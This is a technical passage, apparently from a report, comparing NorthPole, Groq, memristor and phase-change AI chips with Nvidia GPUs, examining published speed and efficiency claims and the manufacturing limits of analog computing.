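Software accounts for part of the difference in speed. An H100 could read three billion 4-bit weights, which take up 1.5 gigabytes, in about 0.45 milliseconds, but IBM measured 2.46 milliseconds per token. According to *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025), standard programs split the work for each token into about a hundred small GPU programs, and the GPU stops loading weights between them. The Stanford team merged them into one program, which ran almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM, the software IBM had used. On an H100, it produced each token of a 2.5-gigabyte model in under a millisecond.

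A similar speed-up would have cut IBM's H100 result to about one millisecond, the same as NorthPole's. NorthPole would still have been about 30 times as energy-efficient at the power IBM assumed, because it was serving 28 users in that time. The Stanford test used short conversations and one user, so it doesn't show that a GPU could get the same speed-up with 28 users.

Most GPU users don't get this speed. Cohere (2026) found in September that vLLM reached only 39 percent of the H100's theoretical speed on a model that uses 3.3 billion weights per token. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra high interactivity on nvidia* describes the same problem on Nvidia's newer B200 processors. NorthPole is therefore faster than GPUs as people usually run them, but better software could remove much of that lead without new hardware.

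### Unequal precision

NorthPole used 4 bits for weights and activations, while the GPUs used 4 bits for weights and 16 for activations. IBM's researchers knew of no GPU software that could run the model with 4-bit activations. Kashif and colleagues incorrectly describe the GPU weights as 16-bit, which would have made the comparison much more unequal.

With one user, the difference hardly matters because the GPU spends its time reading weights, which were the same size on both systems. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's performance mainly to memory bandwidth and only secondarily to low precision, and that explanation is convincing for the 72.7 figure.

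It is less convincing for large batches. If the GPUs kept their caches at 16 bits, as vLLM does by default, the caches for 64 full-length conversations would take up about 7.5 gigabytes, five times as much as the weights. At 4 bits they would take up less than 2 gigabytes, so the L4 would have less than half as much data to read for each token. That might be enough to cancel NorthPole's 2.2-fold advantage.

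Low precision reduced accuracy only slightly in this test. IBM first trained the model at 16 bits on a trillion tokens of code, then on another 8.5 billion tokens while rounding the numbers to 4 bits, so that the weights could adapt to the rounding. Given ten attempts at each Python problem, the 4-bit version on NorthPole solved 29.2 percent of the problems at least once, and the original on a GPU solved 30.0 percent. Both scores are low because IBM cut the training short to concentrate on the hardware.

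IBM also compared output per transistor, and with 16 users NorthPole's was almost twice the H100's. This measure favours older chips, which have fewer transistors in the same area. A country short of factory capacity would care more about output per square millimetre. The two chips are almost the same size, and the H100 produced 1.9 times as many tokens per card, although it needed HBM to do so.

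### The price of larger models

DeBole and colleagues later put 288 NorthPole cards into one rack of 18 servers. The rack draws about 30 kilowatts and needs only air cooling and standard network equipment, so an ordinary data centre could install it. It can run 18 copies of the 3-billion-weight model or three copies of Granite 3.3, which has 8 billion weights. They measured Granite 3.3 and calculated how many cards two open models from OpenAI would need.

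| Model | Weights | Cards | Weights per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 | 3 billion | 16 | 188 million |
| Granite 3.3 | 8 billion | 84 | 95 million |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 104 | 192 million |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 440 | 273 million |

A chip with 192 megabytes could hold 384 million weights at 4 bits if it held nothing else. In practice it holds fewer, because the cache and activations take up part of the space and layers don't divide neatly among chips. Granite 3.3 uses 8 bits for its cache and activations, which helps accuracy but takes more room. The 84 chips it runs on have almost the area of a 300 mm wafer, but making them would take more than one wafer because rectangular chips don't fill a round one. A model with a trillion weights would need several thousand chips.

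According to Modha's *About Me*, the rack can generate about 500,000 tokens a second with the smaller Granite model but only about 30,000 with the larger one. The larger model has 2.7 times as many weights, yet output drops by a factor of 17. This is because the rack holds three copies of the larger model, compared with 18 of the smaller one, and each token takes 2.8 milliseconds instead of one. Each copy serves 28 users in both cases.

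The assembly line is also partly empty, because Granite 3.3 has about 80 stages but the memory has room for only 28 conversations of 2,048 tokens. If all the stages take equally long, roughly two-thirds of the cards are idle at any moment. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations, the number of users fell to 14 and output halved, while the time per token stayed the same. At that rate, one conversation of about 57,000 tokens would fill the cache of all 84 cards. Software agents that read long documents or large programs can need more than that.

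The energy advantage shrinks as well. The 84 cards and their six servers drew 10.0 kilowatts and produced 9,552 tokens a second, including the time spent reading prompts. That is about one token per joule for the whole system, or 2.3 for the cards alone. DeBole and colleagues don't compare this with a GPU. If the H100's efficiency with 16 users fell in proportion to model size, it would produce about 1.8 tokens per joule, and NorthPole's advantage would drop from 8.8 times to about 1.3. This estimate is rough, but it suggests the 2024 result doesn't hold for larger models.

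The version of the model on NorthPole averaged 56.8 for accuracy across 19 tests, compared with 56.4 for the original. Adapting the model to lower precision took up to two weeks on eight H100s, so NorthPole's users still need conventional processors to prepare their models.

### SRAM in commercial use

NorthPole was still a research prototype in November 2025, but Groq, an American chip company, had already sold access to language models running on a similar principle. *SHIP* (Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues, 2026) describes Groq's first-generation chips, which GlobalFoundries made at 14 nm. Each has about 230 megabytes of SRAM, and Groq links hundreds or thousands of them to run one model without keeping its weights in external memory. Groq's software schedules every chip's work in advance, cycle by cycle, to keep the chips synchronised. The service handled hundreds of billions of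 tokens a day. It is much stronger evidence than NorthPole that an older FinFET node can support a commercial AI service.

Bitar and colleagues report the same trade-off that IBM found, in which capacity becomes the limit once bandwidth is plentiful. Groq's engineers, now at Nvidia, have since moved the design to Samsung's 4 nm process. The new chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, little more than twice as much as before, although the newer node nominally allows at least eight times the density. The two chips may differ in size and in how they use their area, but SRAM has generally shrunk less than logic at recent nodes. An older process is therefore less of a disadvantage for storing weights than for arithmetic.

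The new manufacturing process doesn't remove the limit on memory capacity. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* compares the chip with Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Matching that capacity would take 576 of the new chips or 1,500 NorthPoles. Nvidia puts 256 of the new chips in a rack and adds 12 terabytes of DDR5, a common type of external memory, for large models. Designers can also stack memory on the processor, as in the Chinese DF1000 at 14 nm.

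NorthPole's most recent public test was a much smaller task than serving a large language model. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing* describes how the chip, installed in an aircraft, detected test vehicles on the ground from sensor images. The laboratory says the chip used much less power than other commercial AI processors, but gives no figures. Modha publicised the test in June 2026, left IBM in July and founded a start-up in August, but hasn't disclosed what it will make.

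## Peking University's memristor chips and the comparisons with Nvidia processors

Two groups at Peking University have made memristor chips at 40 nm that news reports called hundreds or even a thousand times faster than Nvidia processors. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) describes the first, which uses RRAM to solve systems of linear equations. The second, from July 2026, uses phase-change memory to reconstruct the surface of a brain from scans.

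Both comparisons with Nvidia cover small, specialised calculations, and neither group has reported running a language model on its chip. The speed figures would matter a great deal if they held for AI in general, because several Chinese foundries can make chips at 40 nm.

### Arithmetic with currents

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memristor at each crossing. Each memristor stores a number as its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a memristor equals its conductance times the voltage across it, so applying a voltage to a column multiplies that voltage by every number stored in the column. The currents from the memristors in each row add up on a shared wire.

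Suppose the first row of a 2 × 2 crossbar has conductances of 20 and 10 microsiemens and the second row has 10 and 30. With 0.1 volts on the first column and 0.2 on the second, the rows carry these currents:

- Row 1: 20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.2 = 4 microamps
- Row 2: 10 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.2 = 7 microamps

Ignoring units, the crossbar has multiplied the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) by the vector (1, 2) to get (4, 7). All four multiplications happen at the same time, and a 256 × 256 crossbar would do 65,536 in one step. Zuo and colleagues measured about 60 nanoseconds for a multiplication on their chip.

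Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store a matrix as the difference between two arrays. Most also add a transistor to each cell so they can program it without disturbing its neighbours. *BlockAMC* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical size limit for arrays of cells that store several bits at roughly 256 × 256. In larger arrays, more cells get stuck in one state, and wire resistance distorts the result.

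### Running the multiplication backwards

Solving Ax = b means finding the voltages x that would produce known currents b. Pan and colleagues show how the same components can do this with different wiring. An amplifier at the end of each row drives one of the columns, and the known currents b enter the rows with the opposite sign. As long as the currents in a row don't cancel out, its amplifier keeps changing its output, which also changes the currents in the other rows. The circuit settles when the net current in every row is zero, which means that Ax − b = 0 and the amplifiers' voltages are the solution x.

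In the 2 × 2 example, feeding in −4 and −7 microamps would make the amplifiers settle at 0.1 and 0.2 volts. These voltages represent x = 1 and y = 2, the solution to the equations 2x + y = 4 and x + 3y = 7.

A digital processor usually solves such equations by eliminating one variable after another, and the work grows with the cube of the number of equations. For 128 equations, it takes about 700,000 multiplications. The analog circuit's settling time depends on the speed of its amplifiers and on the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, but not directly on the number of equations. That eigenvalue is close to zero when some of the equations nearly repeat others. Zuo and colleagues measured a settling time of about 120 nanoseconds for a 4 × 4 matrix.

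### From three bits to 24

The difficulty is precision. The team uses eight conductance levels in each tantalum oxide RRAM cell, or three bits. To program a cell, the equipment applies a voltage pulse, reads the conductance, and adjusts it until it falls within the right range. This worked for all 400 cells tested. Even so, the solver's answers in one experiment were off by 19 percent on average, a precision of only about 2.4 bits.

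For multiplication, the team gets around the limit with bit-slicing. A 12-bit number has four digits in base eight. For example, 1,234 is 2 × 512 + 3 × 64 + 2 × 8 + 2. One array stores the first digit of every number in the matrix, another stores the second digit, and so on. Each array multiplies its digits by the input, and digital circuits scale the results and add them. The team also slices the inputs, because the multiplication chip accepts only ones and zeros. One 4 × 4 problem took 288 of these small multiplications, and all 1,152 resulting numbers were exactly right.

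Slicing doesn't work for solving equations, because the inverse of a sum isn't the sum of the inverses. For example, 1/(2 + 3) is not 1/2 + 1/3. Zuo and colleagues therefore combine a coarse solver with precise multiplication, a method called iterative refinement. The solver stores only the first digit of each number in the matrix and finds a rough x. The multiplication chip then calculates Ax precisely, and subtracting the result from b gives the remaining error. The solver treats this error as a new b and finds a correction to x.

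The equation 2.6x = 5.2, whose solution is 2, shows how the method converges. If the solver can store only whole numbers, it uses 3 instead of 2.6, and its first answer is 5.2 / 3 = 1.733. Precise multiplication gives 2.6 × 1.733 = 4.507, which is 0.693 too low. Dividing 0.693 by 3 gives a correction of 0.231, so the second answer is 1.964. The third is 1.995. Each cycle divides the error by 7.5, which adds about three bits of precision. Zuo and colleagues saw about the same rate on a real 4 × 4 matrix, where the solution reached 24 bits in nine cycles.

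The method fails if the coarse matrix is too different from the precise one. It also works less well on matrices with a high condition number, a measure of how much small errors can grow in the answer. The solver alone was accurate to four to five bits at a condition number of 1.6 but only 2.4 bits at 7.7, and the highest condition number the team reports testing was 34. Matrices in science and machine learning can have condition numbers in the thousands or millions. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by Zhong Sun, who led the RRAM work, acknowledges that such matrices may need further mathematical preparation before an analog circuit can solve them.

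The largest matrix the team inverted was 16 × 16. The hardware was a set of separate parts controlled by a PC, far from a finished processor. An 8 × 8 RRAM array sat on a circuit board with separately packaged amplifiers and converters, and a second chip with about a million cells did the multiplication. Both RRAM chips came from a commercial 40 nm production line.

The experiment used the solver on 4 × 4 blocks, so the team split the matrix twice using Pan and colleagues' BlockAMC method. The method resembles substitution in school algebra. The solver finds a provisional answer for half of the unknowns, uses it to find the other half, and then corrects the first half. Each split replaces one large inversion with three inversions and two multiplications of half the size. After ten cycles, the inverse matrix was correct to 24 bits, with errors of less than one part in a million.

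The team also used the equipment to decode simulated radio signals at a mobile base station with 128 antennas and eight users. After three cycles, it made no more errors than a digital processor working at 32-bit precision. This may be the best use for the solver, because the matrices are small and a base station needs the answers quickly.

### A thousand times one core

Zuo and colleagues write in their abstract that the approach "could offer" 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors at equal precision. The South China Morning Post reported the speed figure with the qualification "with future improvements". Live Science omitted the qualification from the headline of *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* and presented the chip as already 1,000 times faster than high-end Nvidia GPUs.

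Zuo and colleagues compare their solver's throughput with that of a single core of an H100, the server version of which has 16,896 such cores. For 128 equations, they project about 10 times the throughput of one core, which is less than a thousandth of the whole processor's.

Even that projection uses response times measured on small circuits and assumes inversion arrays of 32 × 32, while the largest the team has built is 8 × 8. Two further assumptions bring the figure close to 1,000. If a single array could handle all 128 equations, throughput would rise by roughly another factor of 10. If better amplifiers cut the solver's response time from 120 to 20 nanoseconds and faster circuits cut the multiplication time from 60 to 10, it would rise by a factor of 4. Combined with the earlier gain, these rounded factors multiply to about 400, so 1,000 is at the top of the projected range. Throughput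 would still be only 6 percent of an H100's peak.

Arrays of 128 × 128 may not be practical either. Zuo and colleagues explain that an inversion circuit produces large currents because it has to activate all its rows and columns at once, and that it amplifies electrical noise as it settles. They argue that arrays of 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 would already be useful.

Comparing the solver with a single GPU core can be justified for one small set of equations, because an H100 would leave most of its cores idle and the analog circuit might well finish first. With thousands of sets to solve, however, the GPU could spread them over its cores. A single-core comparison also doesn't establish the solver's throughput per square millimetre, especially as converters take up most of the solver's area.

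The energy projection is more informative because it doesn't depend on how many cores the GPU has. For 128 equations, it shows the solver with a 3- to 5-fold advantage in energy efficiency. The estimate covers the solver, the multiplication and the converters, but apparently not the energy for writing a new matrix into the memristors. That energy could be significant for a base station, whose matrix changes as people move around.

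The throughput figures also count operations that the analog circuit never performs. Zuo and colleagues credit it with the number of operations a digital processor would need to solve the same equations. Doubling the number of equations quadruples the number of cells but multiplies the credited operations by eight, so each cell appears to do more work as the array grows. In multiplication, which language models mostly need, the operations and the number of cells both quadruple, so the work per cell stays the same.

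### A commercial chip for small equations

A Chinese company called Anatrix has since put the solver on a single chip, the AX100. *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世* (张, 2026) reports that the company completed a trial production run in October 2026. The chip solves a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds at about 80 milliwatts, or at most 8 billionths of a joule per solution. Anatrix says the chip can be made with a mature process and that the whole supply chain could be Chinese.

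Anatrix reports 20 to 207 times the throughput and about 28 to 61 times the energy efficiency of existing digital chips and GPUs on 128 × 128 matrices from radio signals. These figures are more credible than a projection because a chip now exists. But 张 doesn't name the GPU or say how many problems it was solving at once, and a GPU solving one matrix at a time would be easy to outperform.

Anatrix also tested the chip in training two neural networks, one with 2.93 million weights and the other with 2.72 million. The smaller was a Transformer, the design behind most language models. Ordinary training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A second-order method also uses how the slope of the error changes, multiplying each adjustment by the inverse of a matrix that describes this curvature. It usually needs fewer adjustments, but inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation.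 For 2.72 million weights, the full matrix would have more than 7 trillion entries, so practical methods use much smaller approximations.

The resources needed to update the weights fell by 92 percent for the first network and 56 percent for the Transformer. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) attributes the savings to "the method tested with the chip", so it is unclear how much of them came from the chip itself. Running a second-order method on a GPU can also reduce the number of updates. Wherever the savings came from, a conventional processor could still do most of the computation, since training also requires running the network forwards and backwards to measure its errors. The Transformer was about a thousandth the size of the model IBM ran on NorthPole.

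### Computing with drift

A phase-change cell contains a small piece of an alloy, usually of germanium, antimony and tellurium. A short, strong pulse melts part of it, which then cools so fast that it becomes glassy and conducts poorly. A longer, weaker pulse lets it crystallise and conduct well. Partial melting or crystallisation gives conductance levels in between.

The glassy material doesn't stay exactly as the pulse left it. Its atoms slowly rearrange themselves, and the conductance falls roughly as follows:

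G(t) = G0 × (t / t0)^−ν

Here G0 is the conductance at a time t0 after programming, and ν measures the strength of the drift. If ν is 0.05, the conductance falls by about 11 percent each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. Drift is normally a nuisance because it changes stored weights, but Yuchao Yang's group at Peking University, working with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found a calculation in which it is useful.

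The calculation is a neural dynamical system, which combines a neural network with a differential equation. To reconstruct the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, the system gradually deforms a smooth closed surface until it matches a scan. The network calculates how each point on the surface should move, and the system moves the points in small steps. Steps that are too large make the result inaccurate, and steps that are too small make the calculation take too long. A conventional program tries a step, estimates the error, and tries another size if necessary.

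On Yang's chip, the conductance of a phase-change cell represents the step size. After a programming pulse, the conductance drifts by a predictable amount, and the chip uses this drift to search for a suitable step. According to 刁 (2026), *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世*, this replaces much of the calculation, comparison and memory traffic that digital circuits would need.

Other phase-change cells store the network's weights in a crossbar. *Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) reports that a pair of cells represents each weight, with eight positive and eight negative levels. The matrices range from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128, so the largest has just 16,384 weights. Each step in solving the differential equation uses the network four times and combines the results.

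The two sets of arrays occupy 0.28 mm², excluding supporting circuits such as converters, and run at 50 MHz. With the program's error limit set at one part in ten million, one iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds, or about 106,000 clock cycles, so it probably covers many points on the surface.

The headline of Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) is based on comparing the chip's iteration time with signal delays in the cortex. Cortical signals take tens of milliseconds to travel, and the chip completes an iteration in less than ten. The comparison doesn't account for how much computation a brain does in that time.

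### Fifty times or 478 times

The headline figure of 478 comes from the least demanding setting of the cortex test. The table uses Maier's figures for the full reconstruction and the speed-ups the researchers reported.

| Permitted error | Nvidia A100 | Phase-change chip | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ (loosest) | 1.8 seconds | 3.8 milliseconds | 478 times |
| 10⁻⁷ (tightest) | 21 seconds | 426 milliseconds | 50 times |

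News reports tended to combine the results from the two settings. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, wrote that the chip reconstructs the surface in less than half a second, "making it 50 to 478 times faster" than an A100. The chip is 50 times faster at the setting where it takes nearly half a second.

Maier explains that the researchers combined the delay measured on the hardware with a simulation of the rest of the system, rather than measuring the whole task on the chip. The comparison also uses an old GPU, the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. The A100 is good at doing thousands of similar calculations in parallel, but this task involves a tiny network and a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. The GPU was probably idle much of the time, as the H100 was when it served a single user in IBM's NorthPole test.

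Keeping the weights in memory also can't explain most of the gain. In *利用物理特性实现存内计算*, a commentary on the work, Zheng and Valov (2026) estimate that moving weights accounts for about a quarter of the delay on conventional hardware, so eliminating it would make the task only a third faster. The search for a step size, with its repeated reading, multiplying and writing, probably accounts for much more. A language model has no step size to search for, so the drift technique wouldn't speed it up.

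The team also compared the chip with digital accelerators designed for neural dynamical systems. It was 3.8 to 36 times as fast and used 12 to 25 times less power. This comparison is a better measure of the memristors' value than the one with a general-purpose GPU.

Software made an even larger difference than the chip. FreeSurfer, a standard program for reconstructing the cortex, takes about 12,000 seconds on 16 processor cores. The neural method, run on an A100 without any memristors, is about 570 times faster at the tightest setting.

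### Noise, drift and conversion in a language model

Running a language model does not involve the kind of equations the RRAM chip solves. According to Ulmann and colleagues, inference can account for more than 90 percent of the energy and cost of large-scale machine learning, so a chip that helps only with training updates leaves most of that energy and cost unchanged. Crossbar multiplication could help with inference, but it would have to stay accurate over dozens of layers.

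Iterative refinement can't provide that accuracy. It works for equations because the multiplication chip can check each answer by computing Ax, and the difference between Ax and b shows how much is left to correct. In a language model, the multiplication is the calculation itself, and there is no known b to check it against.

The errors have several causes. Two cells that receive the same pulses end up with slightly different conductances, and random noise affects every reading. Cells also drift at different rates. If two phase-change cells started with equal conductances but had ν values of 0.04 and 0.06, the first would fall to 58 percent of its starting value between one second and about 12 days after programming, and the second to 44 percent. Multiplying every output by the same factor would correct the average loss but not the difference between the cells.

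A developer can make a network more tolerant of errors by simulating them during training. Ulmann and colleagues say that a network also needs at least some training on the particular chip that will run it, and may need recalibrating as its weights drift. A laboratory can manage this for one chip, but a data centre with 10,000 would have to tune each one repeatedly, whereas it can copy the same file of weights to any number of GPUs. Zheng and Valov list the effect of temperature and the build-up of errors over long periods as open questions for the phase-change chip. Temperature matters in a data centre because processors in busy servers get hot.

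Converters are the other major source of overhead. Digital circuits handle many of the steps between a language model's multiplications, so each crossbar's outputs generally have to be converted back to bits. Bit-slicing makes multiplication precise but adds many more conversions. With three bits per cell, an 8-bit weight needs three cells. If the inputs arrive one bit at a time, an 8-bit input takes eight passes. Each output therefore needs 3 × 8 = 24 conversions, before allowing for negative weights. A crossbar with 256 inputs does 256 multiplications for each output, so it needs roughly one conversion for every 11 multiplications.

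Ulmann and colleagues call the result the "ADC wall", after the analog-to-digital converters, which can take more energy and area than the analog arithmetic. The solver is less affected because refinement corrects its errors and it can use coarse converters of 4 to 8 bits. A language-model chip could avoid conversions by storing more bits in each cell, but it would then need more accurate cells and finer converters. It could also keep signals analog from one layer to the next, but errors would build up.

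Rewriting memristors is also slow, takes a lot of energy, and wears them out a little each time. A chip that had to load one layer after another into the same crossbar would lose much of the benefit of computing in memory, so all the weights need their own cells. The key-value cache, which grows with every token of a conversation, would probably have to stay in ordinary memory.

The chip in the October 2025 experiment has only a million cells. Storing the 3-billion-weight model that IBM ran on NorthPole would take about 6,000 such chips, using two 3-bit cells for each 4-bit weight.

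The technology itself could be much denser. The design on which Zuo and colleagues based their RRAM holds 15.43 million bits per square millimetre at one bit per cell. NorthPole has about 2.3 million bits of SRAM per square millimetre of chip, although that area includes its arithmetic circuits. A 40 nm memristor chip might therefore hold several times as many weights as a 12 nm SRAM chip of the same size, which would ease NorthPole's main limitation. However, Zuo and colleagues' programming test covered 400 cells, and the 3-billion-weight model would need about six billion that hold their levels.

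## TetraMem and the foundries that make memristors

Several foundries can already put millions of memristors on a chip, but nearly all of those devices store ordinary bits. TetraMem, a Californian company founded in 2018, wants the same factories to make memristors that hold many levels of resistance and do arithmetic. In May 2026, it announced the MLX200, a 22 nm chip of this kind that TSMC makes. TetraMem has worked with TSMC since 2019, so its progress is a good measure of how far memristor AI chips are from volume production, even with the best manufacturing partner.

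### Seven years to an evaluation kit

TetraMem's earlier platform, the MX100, used TSMC's 65 nm process. In 2023, the company and its academic partners used it to show that a memristor on top of finished circuits could hold thousands of distinct conductance levels. The MLX200 uses the technology at 22 nm. TetraMem reported that the first chips worked consistently across their arrays, and it promised evaluation kits in the second half of 2026 so that customers could test the chip before ordering it. It described the memristors' endurance and retention as strong but published no figures for either, or for yield.

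The chip is for voice processing, wearable devices and sensors. According to a TetraMem product page, the company's 22 nm chip can perform 0.5 trillion operations a second and hold 4 million 8-bit weights. An H100's peak speed is almost 4,000 times as high when it uses every weight. Synopsys' *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge*, an interview with TetraMem's chief executive, describes a 22 nm TetraMem chip as suited to very small models and not designed for large language models.

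In October 2026, TetraMem finished the design of a larger chip, the MLX300, and sent it for manufacture. According to RRAM-Info's *Tetramem*, it can hold 64 million 4-bit weights, and its target efficiency is 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) lists small language models among the chip's intended uses. About 47 of these chips could hold the 3-billion-weight model that IBM ran on 16 NorthPoles. However, the MLX300 uses a 12 nm FinFET process, so TetraMem is already moving away from mature nodes.

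### Adding memristors to a finished chip

A foundry makes the transistors first, in the usual way. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a design for 28 or 22 nm that leaves this stage unchanged and places each memristor between two of the metal wiring layers above. The memristors are made of hafnium oxide, titanium nitride and titanium, all of which foundries already use.

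Tsiamis, Stathopoulos and Prodromakis (2025), in *A Rapid-prototyping CMOS-RRAM Integration Strategy*, describe the extra steps in detail. Their group at the University of Edinburgh bought 180 nm wafers from a foundry, which stopped after the fourth metal layer and covered it with insulation. The group then added memristors as follows:

1. Thin the insulation to about 100 nm and polish it flat.
2. Etch openings down to the metal.
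3. Deposit titanium nitride and pattern it to form the bottom electrodes.
4. Grow a switching layer of hafnium oxide and nitrogen, about 10 nm thick, by atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film almost one layer of atoms at a time. Pattern this layer too.
5. Deposit and pattern the top electrodes, also of titanium nitride.
6. Fill the openings with metal to connect the memristors to the circuits below.

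This sequence needs four patterning steps before the metal fill. A factory can instead deposit the whole stack and pattern it once. Either way, the process adds little work to a chip with dozens of layers, and the patterns are coarse. RRAM-Info reports that an earlier TetraMem device sat in a hole 240 nm wide, more than six times as wide as the smallest feature that DUV immersion lithography can print. The extra work depends mainly on deposition, etching and polishing tools, some of which fall under separate export controls.

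Materials can be a bigger obstacle than patterning. TetraMem's research devices had platinum bottom electrodes (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Real-time signal processing enabled by fused networks on a memristor-based system*). Many chip factories keep platinum out because it is hard to etch and can contaminate transistors. A laboratory can choose the electrode that gives the best device without having to protect other products on the same line, as a foundry must.

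### Forming and programming

A fresh layer of hafnium oxide is an insulator. In a step called forming, the chip applies a relatively high voltage that pushes some oxygen atoms out of place and leaves a thin conducting filament through the layer. Lower voltages can then partly break or restore the filament, which changes the layer's conductance.

Tsiamis and colleagues' preferred material needs about 2 to 4 volts for forming and 1 to 3 volts for switching, while their titanium oxide devices needed about 9 volts to form. Newer transistors tolerate less voltage, and the 22 nm circuits in SpiNNaker2 run at 0.8 volts or below. A memristor chip therefore needs larger transistors that tolerate higher voltages beside its arrays, and these benefit less from a newer node.

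The best measurements of memristor programming come from NeuRRAM, a 130 nm research chip with 3 million memristors in 48 crossbars. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the chip on whole neural networks. A foundry made the transistors and the first four metal layers, and the researchers added the memristors in a laboratory.

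Like the Peking University team, they alternated pulses with readings, a method called write-verify. To raise a cell's conductance, they started at 1.2 volts and added 0.1 volts with each further pulse. If they overshot the target, they reversed the polarity. They stopped when the cell was within 1 microsiemens of its target, on a scale from 1 to 40. Within the limit of 30 reversals, 99 percent of the cells reached their targets, after an average of 8.52 pulses.

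Wan and colleagues estimate that a chip with all the programming circuits built in would take 56 microseconds to program each cell. If the MLX300 uses two cells per weight, as NeuRRAM does, programming its 64 million weights one cell at a time would take about two hours. A factory would have to program many cells at once, which requires more converters and therefore more silicon.

The conductance also changes after programming, mostly within the first second. The average standard deviation of this change was 2.8 microsiemens, almost three times the programming tolerance. Three rounds of rechecking all the cells and reprogramming those that had changed too much reduced it to about 2 microsiemens.

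That remaining error is harmless for storage but serious for arithmetic. Suppose a cell has 16 evenly spaced levels between 1 and 40 microsiemens, enough to store four bits. The levels are 2.6 microsiemens apart, so a random error with a standard deviation of 2 microsiemens would leave about half of the cells closer to a neighbouring level than to their own. With eight levels, about one cell in seven would be wrong. With two levels, 39 microsiemens apart, practically none would be. This is largely why foundries can sell RRAM for storage while analog chips are still being evaluated.

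### What NeuRRAM achieved on real networks

Wan and colleagues added random noise to the weights during training rather than trying to make every weight exact. In a simulation using CIFAR-10, the image-recognition test that Darwin3's designers also used, this raised accuracy from 25.34 percent to 85.99 percent.

The real chip's accuracy was 83.67 percent. The simulation overestimated it by 2.32 percentage points, even though it included the two kinds of error that earlier studies usually modelled. Simulated accuracy for a larger memristor chip may therefore also be too high.

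To recover the loss, Wan and colleagues programmed one layer of the network onto the chip, measured its outputs, and retrained the remaining layers in software to compensate. They repeated this for each layer and reached 85.7 percent accuracy, compared with 87.03 percent for the same network in software with 4-bit weights. The chip also scored 99.0 percent on handwritten digits and 84.7 percent on spoken commands. These are good results, measured on hardware with the full test sets, but a manufacturer would have to repeat the retraining for every chip or accept lower accuracy.

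The CIFAR-10 network had about 274,000 weights, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as the model IBM ran on NorthPole. Errors built up from layer to layer even at that size. One cause was that several crossbars working at once draw so much current that the voltage falls along the wires, and every multiplication comes out slightly low. Wan and colleagues expect this to get worse as chips use more crossbars.

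*Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) traces the problem to the filaments, which conduct too well. The memristor chip in *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver*, for example, uses conductances up to 650 microsiemens. At 0.2 volts, 256 such cells on one wire would carry 33 milliamps. At 10 microsiemens, they would carry half a milliamp. Some tantalum oxide memristors can hold eight conductance levels below 10 microsiemens. Storage avoids this problem because it reads only one cell on each wire at a time.

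### The chip from SK hynix and the University of Southern California

TetraMem and the HBM supplier SK hynix also announced a joint research project in November 2024 and published the result in July 2026 with researchers from the University of Southern California. SK hynix made the memristors and added them on top of 65 nm circuits, so TetraMem's approach doesn't depend on TSMC alone.

The chip has ten processing units, nine of which contain a crossbar of 256 × 256 memristors. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* gives a peak of 0.254 trillion operations a second for each unit, or 2.54 trillion if all ten could run together, which the researchers haven't shown. Even that theoretical total is less than 1/700 of the H100's peak when the H100 uses every weight.

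The chip achieves 21.3 trillion operations per second per watt at a clock speed of 100 MHz and 11.9 trillion at 400 MHz, about four to eight times the H100's peak efficiency at 8 bits. This comparison overstates the memristors' advantage, because their weights have an effective precision of only about 4 bits and the figures don't come from a full chip running a network.

Each memristor holds slightly more than two bits, so the designers use a second set of cells to correct the programming errors of the first. TetraMem had demonstrated thousands of levels three years earlier, on different devices. Carefully tuning one memristor to hold a level is far easier than getting 65,536 neighbouring memristors to hold theirs at the same time.

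The tenth unit handles a type of calculation poorly suited to ordinary crossbars. Small image-recognition networks often apply a separate 3 × 3 filter to each channel of an image. Each filter has only nine weights, so most of the cells in an ordinary crossbar would go unused. TetraMem ran the selection lines diagonally, which lets 28 filters, with 252 weights in total, work side by side without wasting cells.

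As a test, the team ran a network with about 36,000 weights on Visual Wake Words, the task of detecting whether a picture contains a person. The network used six of the ten units and was right 80.36 percent of the time, the same as a 4-bit version in software.

Wang and colleagues had earlier used a ten-crossbar chip from TetraMem to recognise spoken digits with 94.72 percent accuracy. The root-mean-square error in one programmed matrix was 6.4 percent, and software had to correct for each output converter's different offset and slope. The team projects that a 12 nm version would have 49 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100, but that figure covers only the crossbar.

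Wan and colleagues likewise expect a combined measure of NeuRRAM's energy efficiency and speed to improve 100 to 1,000 times if the design moves from 130 nm to 7 nm. The memristors gain little from a newer node, but the converters and digital circuits around them gain a lot. An analog chip made on an older process can work, but not as well as one made on a newer process.

### Yield, endurance and retention

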